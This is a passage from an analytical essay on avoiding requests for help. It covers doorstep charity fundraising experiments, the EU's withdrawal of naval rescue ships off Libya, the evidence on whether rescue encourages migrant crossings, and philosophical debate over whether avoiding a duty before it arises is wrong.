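|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the door | 40.9% | −3.9 points | −9.7 points |
| Gave anything | 6.3% | −0.1 | −2.0 |
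| Gave $10 or less | 4.1% | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| Gave more than $10 | 2.2% | +0.2 | 0.0 |

The plain flyer reduced the number of households opening the door by about 9%, and the flyer with a box reduced it by 23%. Of the households that received the flyer with a box, 10% to 12% ticked it. The plain flyer hardly affected how many people gave, but the box cut the number of givers by roughly a third, and nearly all the lost gifts were of $10 or less. The small size of the lost gifts suggests social pressure, because someone who gives only to end an awkward conversation probably gives little.

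The evidence about giving is weaker than the evidence about answering the door. Not every condition ran in every period, so the changes in the table are adjusted for the date, the town and the individual fundraiser. Before adjustment, the share of households giving to the hospital was higher with the box (7.9%) than without notice (6.8%). After adjustment, it was 2 points lower with the box, a difference that is not statistically significant on its own. Only about 55 households gave anything in the box condition, so a few gifts could change the result noticeably.

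### Who seeks the visit and who avoids it

In DellaVigna and colleagues' model, a householder who opens the door may enjoy giving, but she feels uncomfortable if she gives less than a socially acceptable amount while the fundraiser is there. They set that amount at $10, the median gift. With their estimates for the hospital, the value of a visit in dollars, compared with being out, is

value = a × ln((10.6 + g) / 10.6) − g − 0.375 × (10 − g).

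In this formula, g is the gift and a is the household's altruism toward the hospital. Because of the logarithm, each extra dollar given brings less satisfaction than the one before. The last term is the social pressure, which applies only to gifts below $10. It costs the householder 37.5 cents for every dollar by which she falls short, so giving nothing costs her $3.75.

A householder who has read the flyer can also change her chance of being home and answering the door, which is normally 41%. A change of 10 percentage points costs her about 13 cents, and a change of 20 points costs four times as much. Under these assumptions, she does best by raising or lowering her chance of answering by 4 points for every dollar she expects to gain or lose from the visit.

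An altruism of 13 is about average among households that care about the hospital at all. With no social pressure, a household at that level would give $2.40 and be 25 cents better off than if it gave nothing. On the doorstep, a gift of $2.40 also causes $2.85 worth of discomfort, for a net loss of $2.60. Refusing would leave the householder $3.75 worse off, while giving $10 leaves her only $1.36 worse off. She therefore gives $10 and wishes that the fundraiser had not come. If she has read the flyer, her chance of answering the door falls from 41% to 36%. If the flyer has a box, she ticks it and the hospital loses $10.

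A household with an altruism of 16 would also give exactly $10, but it would gain 63 cents from the visit, so it would try to be home. The fundraiser cannot tell from the gifts which household was glad to give. Their responses to the flyer distinguish them, because the other household uses the warning to avoid her.

| Household's altruism | Gift without pressure | Gift on the doorstep | Value of the visit | Chance of answering after reading the flyer |
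|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | −$3.75 | 26% |
| 13 | $2.40 | $10 | −$1.36 | 36% |
| 16 | $5.40 | $10 | +$0.63 | 44% |
| 25 | $14.40 | $14.40 | +$7.05 | 70% |

The model can explain why the plain flyer kept people from the door without reducing the number of gifts. Most of those who stayed away would have refused anyway, and generous people who made sure to be home replaced the reluctant givers. But the model does not fully explain the effect of the box. It predicts that 6.3% of households with the box would give to the hospital, compared with an adjusted figure of 5.2%, and it predicts too many gifts to the hurricane center.

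### What a visit costs the household

To express the discomfort in dollars, DellaVigna and colleagues needed to know how strongly people respond to a visit they would like or dislike. They sent students to another 11,900 households with a short survey, varying its length and payment and announcing some visits with flyers. In 2009, after adjustment, 38% of households answered the door when a flyer announced an unpaid five-minute survey, and 44% did when it offered $10.

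The model implies that only about a third of households saw and remembered the flyer. If each dollar of expected loss lowers those households' chance of answering the door by 4 percentage points, it lowers the rate across all households by about 1.4 points. By this rough calculation, the observed fall of 3.9 points implies that an answered visit cost the average household about $2.80.

In the full model, the estimated cost of refusing is $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the hurricane center. The hospital estimate ranges from $2.42 to $5.00, depending on the assumed distribution of altruism. About three quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without pressure, but only about half were glad of the visit.

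A visit for the hospital left the average household $1.10 worse off, counting those where nobody answered. It raised an average of 72 cents, or 24 cents after paying the fundraiser. The $1.10 includes the money people gave, so the campaign did more good than harm only if each dollar the hospital received, after wages, was worth at least $4.50 to society. The hurricane center's campaign cost more in wages than it raised, and it also left the average household worse off.

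With the box, the average household's estimated loss falls to 56 cents and the hospital's estimated net income rises to 29 cents per household. Each dollar raised would then need to be worth only about $1.90 to offset that loss. DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that a box can benefit both sides, since it spares reluctant people the visit and lets willing donors plan to be home. The benefit to households is plausible, but the benefit to charities is a model estimate. In the actual fundraising, the box reduced donations across the two charities by about 30 cents per household, a fall at the edge of statistical significance.

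The estimates may also include costs unrelated to charity. By the same method, the estimated cost of refusing to answer a survey is $6.20, more than that of refusing to help a children's hospital. People are unlikely to feel guiltier about turning away a student with a questionnaire, so some of the cost is probably the nuisance of being disturbed, or unease about a stranger at the door.

DellaVigna and colleagues reply that people who like the charity but dislike the visit could have given by mail or online, and only one household did. This shows that few people were eager to give another way. But someone who would give $5 at the door may not bother to mail it, and someone who would have refused at the door had no donation to send. Since most households gave nothing, the lack of mail donations cannot show why those households disliked being visited.

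The $3.75 is nearly fifty times the 8 cents that Andreoni and colleagues estimated for refusing a bell ringer. A doorstep conversation is longer and more personal, but the methods differ too much for the comparison to mean much. The supermarket estimate came from shoppers who could easily walk around a corner, whereas the Chicago estimate depends on a complete model of how households respond to flyers.

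### Social pressure and empathy

If a spoken request creates more pressure than a bell, the social-pressure model can explain the supermarket results too. That model and Andreoni and colleagues' empathy account both imply that people will avoid a request when they can do so easily, and that a stronger request will raise more money but drive more people away. Both can also explain why refusing the hospital seems to be more unpleasant than refusing the hurricane center. Sick children arouse more sympathy than hurricane research, and turning away a popular charity is also more embarrassing.

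The accounts differ over whether the request changes what the householder wants. In the social-pressure model, she wants the same things before and during the visit. She knows in advance that refusing will be unpleasant, and the unpleasantness ends when the fundraiser leaves. In the empathy account, she would rather keep her $10 when she reads the flyer, but she wants to give it when she hears about the children.

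DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge that their welfare estimates reflect only the preferences of the person reading the flyer if people dislike the idea of giving at that point but like giving face to face. Someone may see giving as a loss beforehand but be glad afterward. Andreoni and colleagues report that people who gave in Andreoni and Rao's earlier laboratory experiment were happy they had given. This is some reason to doubt that half of all donors are worse off, though people may say they are happy with a gift because they have already made it.

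One result from Chicago fits social pressure better. In September and October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, people gave much less overall, but a plain flyer slightly increased the number of givers. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that people could use hard times as an acceptable excuse, which made refusing less awkward. They caution that the sample from those months is too small for a firm conclusion. People who feared for their jobs would also have had less to give.

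Evidence from the hidden-payoff game gives the empathy account little support. Grossman and Hua cite two studies in which cues meant to arouse empathy did not change how many people stayed ignorant. But such cues could make some people care enough to look and others more eager to avoid looking, and the two effects might cancel out.

An experiment could test whether householders avoid fundraisers because of social pressure or to control their empathy. The flyer would announce what kind of visit to expect. Some fundraisers would tell a moving story about a particular child, while others would give only the name of the hospital. Half of each group would wait for an answer, and the other half would leave a prepaid envelope and go, so that nobody would know who had given. If social pressure is the reason, householders should mainly avoid the fundraisers who wait. If they are trying to control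 their empathy, they should avoid the moving story even when the fundraiser will not wait.

The researchers could then offer donors a confidential refund. Donors who gave under pressure should want their money back as soon as the fundraiser leaves, while those who gave out of empathy should want it back only after the feeling fades, if at all. The online experiment by Figueroa and colleagues compared the two triggers but did not involve a visitor at the door.

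### Avoiding requests when nobody is there

People also avoid requests made by a machine or by e-mail. In the Chicago model, discomfort arises only while a fundraiser is present, so these cases test whether that assumption is too narrow.

In *The hidden costs of nudging*, Damgaard and Gravert (2018) found that reminders from a charity increased donations but also led more people to unsubscribe from its mailing list. In a 2016 version of the paper, they describe an experiment with about 17,000 past donors to a Danish charity. Everyone received an e-mail asking for a gift within ten days, and some received a reminder a week later.

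People might unsubscribe because the latest e-mail annoyed them or because they want to avoid future ones. To find out which, Damgaard and Gravert changed one sentence in an e-mail to another 43,000 past donors. Some read that the charity wrote about once a month, and others that it would write only once in the next three months. Those told to expect fewer e-mails were less likely to unsubscribe, although both groups had just received almost the same request. At least some of those who unsubscribed were therefore trying to avoid future requests.

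Damgaard and Gravert estimate that each reminder costs a non-donor $2.35, while the charity gains only 18 cents per potential donor after accounting for lost subscribers. The $2.35 seems high for an e-mail that takes seconds to delete, and it exceeds the estimated cost of turning away the hurricane center's fundraiser in person. Even if the true figure is much lower, social pressure from a visitor cannot explain it. The cost could come from guilt or from annoyance at unwanted e-mail.

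Knutsson, Martinsson and Wollbrant (2013), in *Do people avoid opportunities to donate?*, found that recycling at a large Swedish store chain dropped substantially in the month that deposit machines with a donation option arrived, and kept dropping in the following months. The continuing decline fits avoidance better than confusion about the new machines, which should have faded as customers got used to them. Some customers may have disliked the machines for other reasons, however. Customers may also feel social pressure, because others may be waiting in line behind them when they press the refund button.

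Fundraising can also lead people to avoid purchases that have little to do with the charity. Späth (2021), in *It’s me again… Ask Avoidance and the Dynamics of Charitable Giving*, cites research by Adena and Huck in which people avoided buying opera tickets online after the opera ran an online fundraising campaign. The opera risked losing ticket sales as well as donations.

Some charities offer not to ask again. This removes some of the pressure to give, but people may also give more out of gratitude. Späth cites a 2015 study by Kamdar and colleagues in which total donations rose when people could opt out of repeated requests. In his own laboratory experiment, 178 participants in Göttingen could give part of €10 to the Red Cross. Those he asked three times gave €1.44 on average, while those who could decline the later requests gave €1.96. About 30% declined them, although they had to wait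 just as long either way.

The 52-cent difference could easily be due to chance, with only about 45 people in each group. The experiment is better evidence that some people want to avoid repeated requests than that letting them do so raises more money. It also gives charities little reason to fear that the option will sharply reduce donations, though ruling out a modest fall would take a much larger experiment.

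A warning can reduce giving even when people cannot use it to avoid the request. In *The impact of a surprise donation ask* (2018), Exley and Petrie tested whether merely alerting people to a coming request makes them less willing to help. According to the podcast *Agility at Work*, people voted for a charity to win a large cash prize, and half learned in advance that they would then be asked to donate to it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that a drop in click-throughs lowered donations by 10% in a follow-up study.

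A flyer also gives people a day to prepare a refusal, which may be another reason for the lost gifts in Chicago. But the plain flyer gave the same notice as the one with the box, and it hardly changed the number of givers. So preparation alone probably doesn't explain why the box reduced giving, unless generous people who stayed in to meet the fundraiser made up for those who had prepared to refuse.

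The Chronicle of Philanthropy also reports that when the researchers first told people a story about pet adoption, those who knew a request was coming responded just as well as those who did not. If people use a warning to guard against their own empathy, the story should have had less effect on those who had been warned. Perhaps people can avoid an appeal more easily than they can resist one they have already begun to read.

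## Ships kept away from people in distress at sea

Helping people in distress at sea is a legal duty, and people may drown if nobody fulfills it, whereas a householder who avoids a fundraiser costs a charity a few dollars at most. Governments and shipowners can still avoid the duty by keeping their ships away from places where people are likely to need rescue, much as a shopper avoids a bell ringer.

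### The law of rescue

The main rules are in two treaties. One of them, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, obliges each state under Article 98 to impose a duty of rescue on the masters of ships that fly its flag. The *Legal Framework* (2025) of the Cranston Inquiry, a British public inquiry into deaths in the English Channel, sets out the wording. A master must help anyone he finds at sea in danger of being lost. He must also go as fast as possible to people in distress once he learns that they need help, as far as can reasonably be expected of him. Neither duty applies if helping would seriously endanger his ship, crew or passengers.

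Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), a ship's master who receives information from any source that people are in distress must proceed to them at full speed if he is in a position to help. He may refuse only in "special circumstances", which, according to the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List, would probably have to be more than commercial.

The triggers are therefore finding people in danger, learning of their need, and being able to reach them safely. According to a UK government notice, an amendment to SOLAS replaced the words "a signal" with "information". This made the second trigger harder to avoid, because a master who hears of a sinking boat from a passing aircraft cannot object that he received no distress signal. However, neither treaty regulates where a master sails.

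The SOLAS rescue rule is in a chapter that exempts warships unless it expressly provides otherwise, as the UK government's *SOLAS V on safety of navigation* shows. A naval captain's duty to rescue therefore rests mainly on Article 98 and on custom. *(No) Help in Sight*, a paper on unmanned ships, calls the duty a very old customary rule and reports that an Italian court considered it so fundamental that two states could not set it aside by agreement.

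Coastal states also have a duty to maintain adequate search-and-rescue services. A state that moves a warship away from people in distress still has that duty, but the ship's captain may then never have to rescue anyone.

### Operation Sophia loses its ships

The European Union launched Operation Sophia in June 2015 to find and destroy people smugglers' boats off Libya. Its ships regularly came across people in distress. In the first ten months of 2016, the operation's command, EUNAVFOR MED, counted 154 "SOLAS events", in which it rescued 20,980 people. *From Sophia to Irini*, by the Italian institute IAI, puts the total number of people rescued by March 2019 at 44,916.

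By then the operation had only two ships and seven aircraft, according to the defense publisher Janes. On March 29, 2019, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, extended the operation by six months. Its *Council Decision (CFSP) 2019/535* (2019) does not mention the ships. A separate Council document records that a committee of national representatives told the commander to suspend the ships' deployment temporarily, "for operational reasons". The aircraft stayed, and EU Neighbours South's *The European Union Naval Force Mediterranean* (2019), an official announcement, promised stronger air surveillance and more support for the Libyan coastguard.

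Others gave a different reason for the suspension. Reuters' *EU presses Austria to lift veto on Libya sea patrols* (2020) reported that the ships stopped after Italy said it would no longer take in the people they rescued. Galaski, in *EU Extends its ‘Naval’ Operation With Planes Only*, wrote that governments wanted to appease Italy, which had threatened to shut the operation down. In a September 2019 statement, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EUNAVFOR MED Operation Sophia*, the Council said the ships would remain suspended while governments worked on a solution for where rescued people should disembark. This connects the suspension to the consequences of rescue, although the Council did not say that it wanted fewer rescues.

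An aircrew can see a sinking boat but cannot take anyone aboard. In January 2020, the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, explained that the operation passed its sightings to the responsible rescue coordination centers (Borrell, 2020, *Answer given by Vice-President Borrell on behalf of the European Commission*). The EU kept the information but gave up some of its ability to act on it, like the neighbor who books a trip when his friend needs a cat-sitter. In contrast, a player in a dictator game who leaves the recipient's payoff hidden avoids the information itself.

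### Operation Irini

Governments soon wanted ships again, this time to enforce a UN arms embargo on Libya. In a restricted note of February 12, 2020, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) argued that aircraft could operate for only a few hours a day and that ships were indispensable. The EEAS's *Non-paper on EUNAVFORMED Op. Sophia* (2020) suggested deploying the ships in the east or at least 100 km off the Libyan coast, "where chances to conduct rescue operations are lower".

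Statewatch's *EU diplomats call for changes to Operation Sophia* (2020) interpreted this as a call to limit the saving of lives. Human Rights Watch (2020) went further and wrote that ministers had agreed to deploy warships with the explicit goal of avoiding areas where they might have to respond to migrants in distress. The EEAS's sentence can also be read more mildly, because it describes the same areas as the most relevant to the embargo, and the diplomats may have mentioned rescue only to reassure governments that opposed sending ships. Even so, they presented a lower chance of having to conduct rescues as an advantage of the plan.

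Ministers agreed on the new operation five days later. Borrell (2020), in *Foreign Affairs Council*, said afterward that Sophia had covered the whole Libyan coast but that surveillance should now concentrate on the east, where the arms were coming from. The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, gave the same reason, according to Agence Europe's *Ministers agree on mission to monitor arms embargo*. His Austrian counterpart, Alexander Schallenberg, emphasized "clear safeguards against misuse by human traffickers". An eastern patrol could serve both aims, intercepting arms while keeping away from the main migration routes, which Borrell noted run from the center and west of the coast.

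The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/472* established Operation Irini on March 31, 2020. It assigns only aircraft to monitor people smugglers and leaves the exact area of operation to planning documents. Under Article 8(3), governments must reconfirm the operation every four months and are to prolong it unless there is substantiated evidence that deploying the ships produces a "pull effect on migration".

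Borrell said that if this happened, the ships would leave the area, though not necessarily the whole Mediterranean. When a journalist asked who would decide whether the effect was big enough, he said he supposed the Council would, on the advice of its military committee. He gave no threshold, saying only that one migrant would not be enough and 100,000 would be too many. Another journalist pointed out that arms traffickers might send out boats full of migrants to drive the warships away. Borrell conceded that this could happen, but defended the clause as necessary to reach an agreement. He also insisted that the law had not changed and that any ship that came across people drowning would have to save them.

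That August, Borrell told the European Parliament that Irini had "never received distress calls and therefore never refused any of them". B2's *In the Mediterranean, Operation Irini did not directly receive a distress call* (2020) reports that he also said Irini's aircraft had identified eight potential distress situations. His answer may be accurate, but an operation can have no calls to refuse because it has stayed where few people will call it.

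### Whether rescue encourages crossings

The governments mainly argue that rescue ships near Libya cause deaths by encouraging people to set out. Austria's chancellor, Sebastian Kurz, called Operation Sophia a ticket to Europe for thousands of illegal immigrants and said it had led to more deaths, according to B2's *Austrian Chancellor tackles Operation Sophia* (2020). If he was right, a government could keep its ships away out of concern for the people at risk. Italy had a different objection, about who would take in the people rescued.

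The EEAS and Borrell replied that crossings had fallen while Sophia's ships were at sea, from 150,000 to about 25,000 by Borrell's figures. This is weak evidence, because Libyan forces began intercepting many more boats in the same period. The Migration Policy Centre's *Sea Rescue NGOs* found no relationship between the presence of private rescue ships and departures from Libya between 2014 and October 2019. ECRE's *New research demonstrates that search and rescue is not a pull factor* adds that the weather, fighting in Libya and a deal between Italy and Libyan militias did affect departures.

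Comparing the number of rescue ships with the number of departures can mislead, because governments and charities send ships when many people are already crossing. *Search-and-rescue in the Central Mediterranean Route does not induce migration* (Rodríguez Sánchez, Wucherpfennig and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates how many people would have tried to cross without each change in rescue policy. It counts monthly attempts as arrivals plus forced returns plus recorded deaths. It then trains a model on the months before each change, using data on conflicts, commodity prices, exchange rates, weather and air traffic, and compares the model's predictions with the attempts counted afterward.

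Crossing attempts stayed close to the prediction during Mare Nostrum, Italy's large rescue operation of 2013–14, and after private rescue ships arrived in August 2014. They fell below it when Libya's coastguard began returning people systematically in 2017. This drop shows that the method can detect a large effect, and it detected none from rescue.

The analysis could still have missed a smaller effect. Mare Nostrum also targeted smugglers and destroyed their boats, which may have offset any encouragement to cross. The model for the private ships was fitted partly to data from ten months when Mare Nostrum was already operating. It therefore tests whether private rescue increased crossings beyond the level under existing rescue operations, and cannot establish how many people would have left if nobody had been rescuing them.

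*Migrants at Sea* (Deiana, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2022) used daily data and reached the opposite conclusion. They reasoned that a flimsy inflatable raft is worth launching only if its passengers are likely to be rescued. Because rafts are more vulnerable to waves than wooden boats, they expected crossings to become more sensitive to the weather if rescue led smugglers to launch extra rafts.

Deiana and colleagues estimate that when rescue was limited and smugglers used sturdy boats, a 10 cm increase in wave height reduced crossings by about 9%. When rescue was intense and all the boats were inflatable, the same increase reduced crossings by about 40%. They conclude that rescue induced more crossings, almost all of them on rafts, and probably increased total deaths. They stress that this does not mean governments should cut rescue, because many more people could afford the journey and migrants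 as a group were probably better off.

The weather result is good evidence that raft crossings vary with the waves, but the inference that there were extra crossings depends on their model of smugglers and migrants. Smugglers also had another reason to switch to rafts, since European forces were destroying wooden boats. Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues object that such models rest on untested assumptions about individual choices. They also find that the recorded death rate was lower during the rescue periods than before or after, although unrecorded deaths make the rate uncertain.

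Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama (2024), in *Strategic choices of migrants and smugglers in the Central Mediterranean sea*, studied how the number of attempted crossings varies with the chance of ending up in Europe rather than back in Libya. They estimate that a fall in this chance from 90% to 50% corresponds to a drop from about 14,600 attempts a month to 3,400. Some of the causation may run the other way, because a coastguard with few boats will catch a smaller share when many people leave at once. The estimate also concerns where people end up, so it does not show that the presence of warships attracts anyone.

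The studies agree that returning people to Libya reduces crossings. It is less certain whether rescue increases them, but a moderate effect is possible. None of the studies isolates the effect of Sophia's ships, so the governments that suspended them acted more on suspicion than on evidence.

### The critics' case and the situation in 2026

Critics reply that people kept leaving after the ships had gone. Human Rights Watch complained that the new patrols would be about as far as possible from where overcrowded boats set out. Sightings from the air do not replace the ships if nobody suitable responds. Libya has had an official rescue zone since 2018, so the responsible coordination center may be Libyan. Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama cite reports that the Libyan coastguard is often unreachable and has abused and shot at migrants.

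The arrangement has lasted, and the Council of the EU (2025) extended Irini until March 31, 2027, adding the task of gathering information on other illegal activities at sea. In the first half of 2026, the rescue group Sea-Watch flew 76 missions over the central Mediterranean and documented 44 boats in distress carrying more than 2,000 people. Its *Factsheet January June 2026* (2026) reports that Libyan and Tunisian forces returned more than 758 people and that the fate of over 95 people is unknown. Alarm Phone, an activist group that runs a hotline for boats in distress, received alerts about 32 boats in January. Its *New measures against migration and new routes by people on the move* reports that private ships rescued six boats that month.

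Both groups campaign against EU border policy, and neither can see every boat. But their counts are direct records of people in distress, and they show that people still needed rescue after the warships left. Sea-Watch also reports that Italy repeatedly detained private rescue ships, and that courts suspended several of the detentions. By detaining a rescue ship, a government prevents its crew from helping people they are trying to find.

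### Merchant ships

The master of a merchant ship has a financial reason to avoid a rescue. In August 2020, the Danish tanker *Maersk Etienne* took 27 people off a small boat at the request of the Maltese authorities, who then refused to let them land. The tanker waited at sea for 38 days, until a ship run by an Italian rescue group took the people aboard.

Liability insurance commonly covers the extra fuel, wages and port charges of a diversion, but not the income the ship loses. Suppose a tanker earns $20,000 a day. A 38-day wait would cost its owner $760,000, while a two-hour detour around the area would cost about $1,700 in lost time. The detour would save money on average if it avoided a chance of such a wait greater than about one in 450. Most rescues end much sooner, so the real incentive is weaker, but a few long stand-offs could still influence an owner who reads about them.

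The penalties for failing to help may not outweigh the incentive to avoid rescues. Lloyd's List notes that neither treaty specifies a sanction, which leaves punishment to national law. A master who chose another route before anyone was in distress has not failed to help anybody.

A captain could also switch off the transponder that broadcasts his ship's position. A coordination center would then be less likely to find the ship and ask for its help. If he heard about the emergency anyway, he would still have a duty to help.

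The evidence that masters do these things is mostly testimony. Survivors have described ships that passed without stopping, and seafarers and rescue groups have spoken of masters who keep away from the migration routes. The survivors' accounts, even if accurate, are not evidence of avoidance, because a master who sees people in danger and sails on has already breached the duty to help. A changed course or a transponder that stops transmitting is ambiguous, because the master may be worried about weather, armed groups or fuel costs, or may be hiding an illegal cargo. Comparing ships' tracks before and after distress alerts, or before and after the navies withdrew, would be more informative than individual stories.

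### Avoidance without anyone refusing

In laboratory experiments, the person who avoids a duty is the one who would have had to fulfill it, but off Libya these roles were split among different people. Ministers negotiated a mandate, a committee suspended the ships, and military planners chose a patrol area. Captains sailed where they were told, and aircrews reported what they saw. None of them had to look at someone in the water and decide to leave. Dana, Weber and Kuang found a similar effect on a small scale when they let two dictators in an experiment share responsibility for a selfish outcome, and both became less generous.

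Like players in a dictator game who pay a dollar to leave, the governments also gave something up. The EEAS itself said that an operation without ships was much less able to enforce the embargo. But Italy did not want to take in more people, Austria feared encouraging crossings, and the other governments needed both countries' consent. These reasons can explain the governments' choice without appealing to guilt or self-image.

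Sophia's sailors had rescued almost 45,000 people and would have had to rescue more if they had stayed. An organization can therefore avoid a duty to rescue even when the people who would do the rescuing are willing, because someone else decides whether they will be close enough to help.

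## Whether it is wrong to avoid a duty before it arises

A captain who never comes near a sinking boat has not broken the law on rescue at sea, and a shopper who uses the far door to avoid being asked for a donation has not refused anyone. Both may still have done something wrong, depending on what a duty to help requires before a situation triggers it.

The rule "if someone asks you for help, help them" can be read in two ways. Let A stand for being asked, H for helping, and O for "one ought to make it true that". On the first reading, O(if A, then H), the rule is a standing duty to make a conditional statement true. That statement is false only when someone asks and gets no help, so a person can comply either by helping or by making sure that nobody asks. A shopper who uses the far door to avoid a charity collector therefore complies as fully as one who is asked and gives. On the second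 reading, if A, then O(H), the rule imposes no duty until someone asks, so the shopper does not breach it on this reading either.

Avoiding a duty before it arises seems wrong in some cases. Suppose a man tells his sick neighbor, "If you call tonight, I'll come," and then unplugs his phone. He has literally kept his word, but the neighbor can fairly complain, because the promise was useful to her only if he stayed reachable. Philosophers disagree about whether duties to help that don't come from a promise also require people to stay reachable.

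### The request and the need

On what can be called the trigger reading, a request or an encounter creates the reason to help. Enoch thinks requests work this way. On the need reading, the other person's need is already a reason to help, and the trigger only makes that reason pressing, for instance by showing that the need is real or that nobody else will meet it. Weltman views requests this way.

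Whether a need can impose a duty before anyone asks for help matters because a duty that already exists also covers the steps needed to fulfill it. Bruno (2024), in *Must We Worry About Epistemic Shirkers?*, gives the example of Leroy, who has promised to attend a party on Friday. On Thursday he locks himself in his basement and flushes away the key. He ought to go to the party, and he cannot go without the key, so he ought not to get rid of it. People who make themselves unable to help before they are asked are in Leroy's position if a need alone can impose a duty, but not if only a request can, because then they had no duty when they acted.

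Both readings can be true of the same act. In *Does Ought Imply Ought Ought?*, Immerman describes Anita, who is the only person at home with a dog that needs walking. She ought to walk it. If Roger asks her to and she agrees, her promise gives her a second obligation to walk it. She could avoid making the promise by hiding from Roger, but the dog would still need walking. Avoiding a trigger removes only the reason to help that the trigger would have added, which is nearly the whole reason to read Enoch's mediocre draft but very little of the reason to save a drowning child.

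The duty to rescue is often stated as a duty to help people in need whom one encounters. Rulli and Wendler (2016), in *The Duty to Take Rescue Precautions*, write that people who "encounter and could save" someone in danger of losing life or limb must do so if the sacrifice is relatively small. A person who takes care never to encounter anyone complies with the duty as worded. But Rulli and Wendler are mainly interested in people who could reasonably have avoided needing rescue, and the duty in their title is a duty to take precautions. If hikers should pack a map so that nobody has to search for them, then moral duties can apply before a rescue is needed, and they could apply to potential rescuers too.

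### Why avoidance may be permissible

The best argument for allowing avoidance is that duties of mutual aid leave people some choice in how they help. A shopper who gives to charity by monthly bank transfer has decided whom to help and how much to give. If he isn't allowed to avoid charity collectors, they make part of that decision for him.

Nobody can meet every need, and people may keep some of their time and emotional strength for themselves. A nurse who has spent the day with dying patients does nothing wrong if she crosses the street on her way home to avoid a fundraiser. Theron Pummer defends permissions of this general kind in his book *The Rules of Rescue*. The University of St Andrews' *Theron Pummer's book—The Rules of Rescue—is officially out* summarizes his view as including "significant permissions not to spend your life helping".

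Pummer's view can also be demanding. He bases requirements to help on preventing serious harm to people in danger, whether near or far, and he asks what a person must do over a whole life. He concludes that someone might have to help as much as a committed effective altruist does, without being required to become one. On such a view, avoiding one collector is much easier to defend than avoiding all of them for fifty years.

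Frances Kamm argues that being near a stranger in need can strengthen the duty to help, which gives some further support to the avoider. The University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations* explains that what is close "looms larger" from a person's own perspective, and that morality allows people to act from that perspective, though those who do so acquire strong duties toward people near them. If nearness strengthens a duty, moving away should weaken it, and few people think that anyone has to live where help is most often needed.

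But Kamm's reasoning also suggests a limit. She links the duty to a prerogative to give one's own interests extra weight. In return, a person who uses this prerogative must take care of what is associated with her, including the area around her. Someone who favors her own interests and also makes sure nobody near her ever needs help enjoys the prerogative while avoiding the responsibility that comes with it.

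A more theoretical worry is that a ban on avoidance might have no clear limit. Almost anything a person does makes some request for help less likely, including wearing headphones or moving to a quieter street. Banning only deliberate avoidance would still allow most of these acts, but a clever avoider might then find a way around the ban.

### Burning a will unread

Sider (1995), in *Sorensen on Unknowable Obligations*, discusses an heir who burns his parents' will without reading it because he fears it requires him to give part of his inheritance to charity. If people can have only duties they are able to know about, and nothing but the will could require the donation, then the heir has no duty to donate once the will is burned. Sider accepts this but adds that the heir breached a duty he could have known about, the duty not to burn the will.

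The philosopher Roy Sorensen had objected that the heir could keep himself ignorant of that duty as well. We would then need another duty not to do that, which he could also evade, and so on forever. Sider replies that each step describes a different heir. The heir who only burned the will knew that he shouldn't. An heir who evaded that duty too would have done wrong at the next step, and Sider has no idea what an heir at the tenth step would be doing.

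Jan Willem Wieland thought the series still needed an answer, because a person might escape every step at once by avoiding moral philosophy altogether. He proposed a duty not to make one's obligations unknowable, including this duty itself. Bruno objects that a duty does not become knowable to everybody by mentioning itself, and that few people outside this small debate would ever think of it. A duty to learn all of one's duties, which Sorensen joked would mean mandatory ethics courses, would cover every case but ask far too much.

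Bruno's own solution compares two people who miss the same kind of news. Terry unsubscribes from a pop singer's feeds because she has taken up moral causes and he would rather not learn what is wrong with his habits. The next day she posts that a brand of sneakers is made with child labor, and a week later he buys a pair. Tammy skips the evening news to keep her mind clear for an exam and misses a report about the same thing. Only Terry suspected that he might learn of a duty, so he knowingly risked doing wrong, like someone who throws a lit firework into a subway entrance without checking whether anyone is there.

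Terry can be blameworthy without knowing which duty he is escaping. Bruno compares him to someone offered a pleasant drug that will make him break a promise, punch a stranger or shout a racist slur, each equally likely. Not knowing which he will do does not excuse taking the drug. On this account, we can blame Terry without positing an endless series of duties, and Tammy is not to blame.

The solution works less well for requests. The sneakers are made by children whether or not Terry knows it, so his ignorance leads him to do something he had strong reason not to do. If a request creates the reason to give, the shopper who uses the far door runs no such risk, because nothing he does inside the store will be wrong for a reason he has avoided learning. His case resembles Terry's only if the charity's need already gave him a duty, and even then he risks much less.

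### Why avoidance may be wrong

Immanuel Kant argues in the *Doctrine of Virtue* (6:457 in the standard edition) that we have a duty not to avoid the places where the poor are found "but rather to seek them out", and not to shun sickrooms or debtors' prisons to escape painful feelings. He reasons that nature gave us the impulse of sympathy to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish. He does not consider feeling sympathy a duty in itself, but he thinks we should cultivate it because it helps us to be useful.

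This applies closely to the shopper whom Andreoni and colleagues describe, who avoids the bell ringer so that he won't feel like giving, and so blocks a motive that might have led him to do more good. Yet Kant also leaves people some discretion about whom to help and how much, so a woman who visits a hospital on Tuesdays does not wrong anyone by staying away on Wednesdays. The passage therefore counts more strongly against a policy of staying away than against any single detour.

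A policy of staying away could also damage a person's character. Stohr (2023) argues in *Kant, Vice, and Global Poverty* that Kantians should attribute rich people's widespread indifference to the poor at least partly to vice, in which self-love and self-conceit interfere with moral commitments. Someone who rarely sees poverty can more easily keep a flattering view of her own generosity.

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) leads to a different criticism. Singer argues that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we should. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should therefore wade in, even though they will get muddy. The principle takes no account of distance, so it applies equally to a stranger ten thousand miles away. TheCollector's *Peter Singer’s Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, a popular summary,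 adds that if distance did matter, people could escape moral demands by running away.

That addition does not refute Kamm, who could hold both that nearness strengthens duties and that it is wrong to leave in order to weaken them. Singer's principle also gives no reason to treat avoidance as a special wrong. A shopper who keeps his dollar by using the far door to avoid a charity bell ringer is no worse than someone who kept a dollar by staying at home, since both could have sent it where it was badly needed. If he avoids the ringer so he can give the dollar to a charity that will do more with it, he has acted well.

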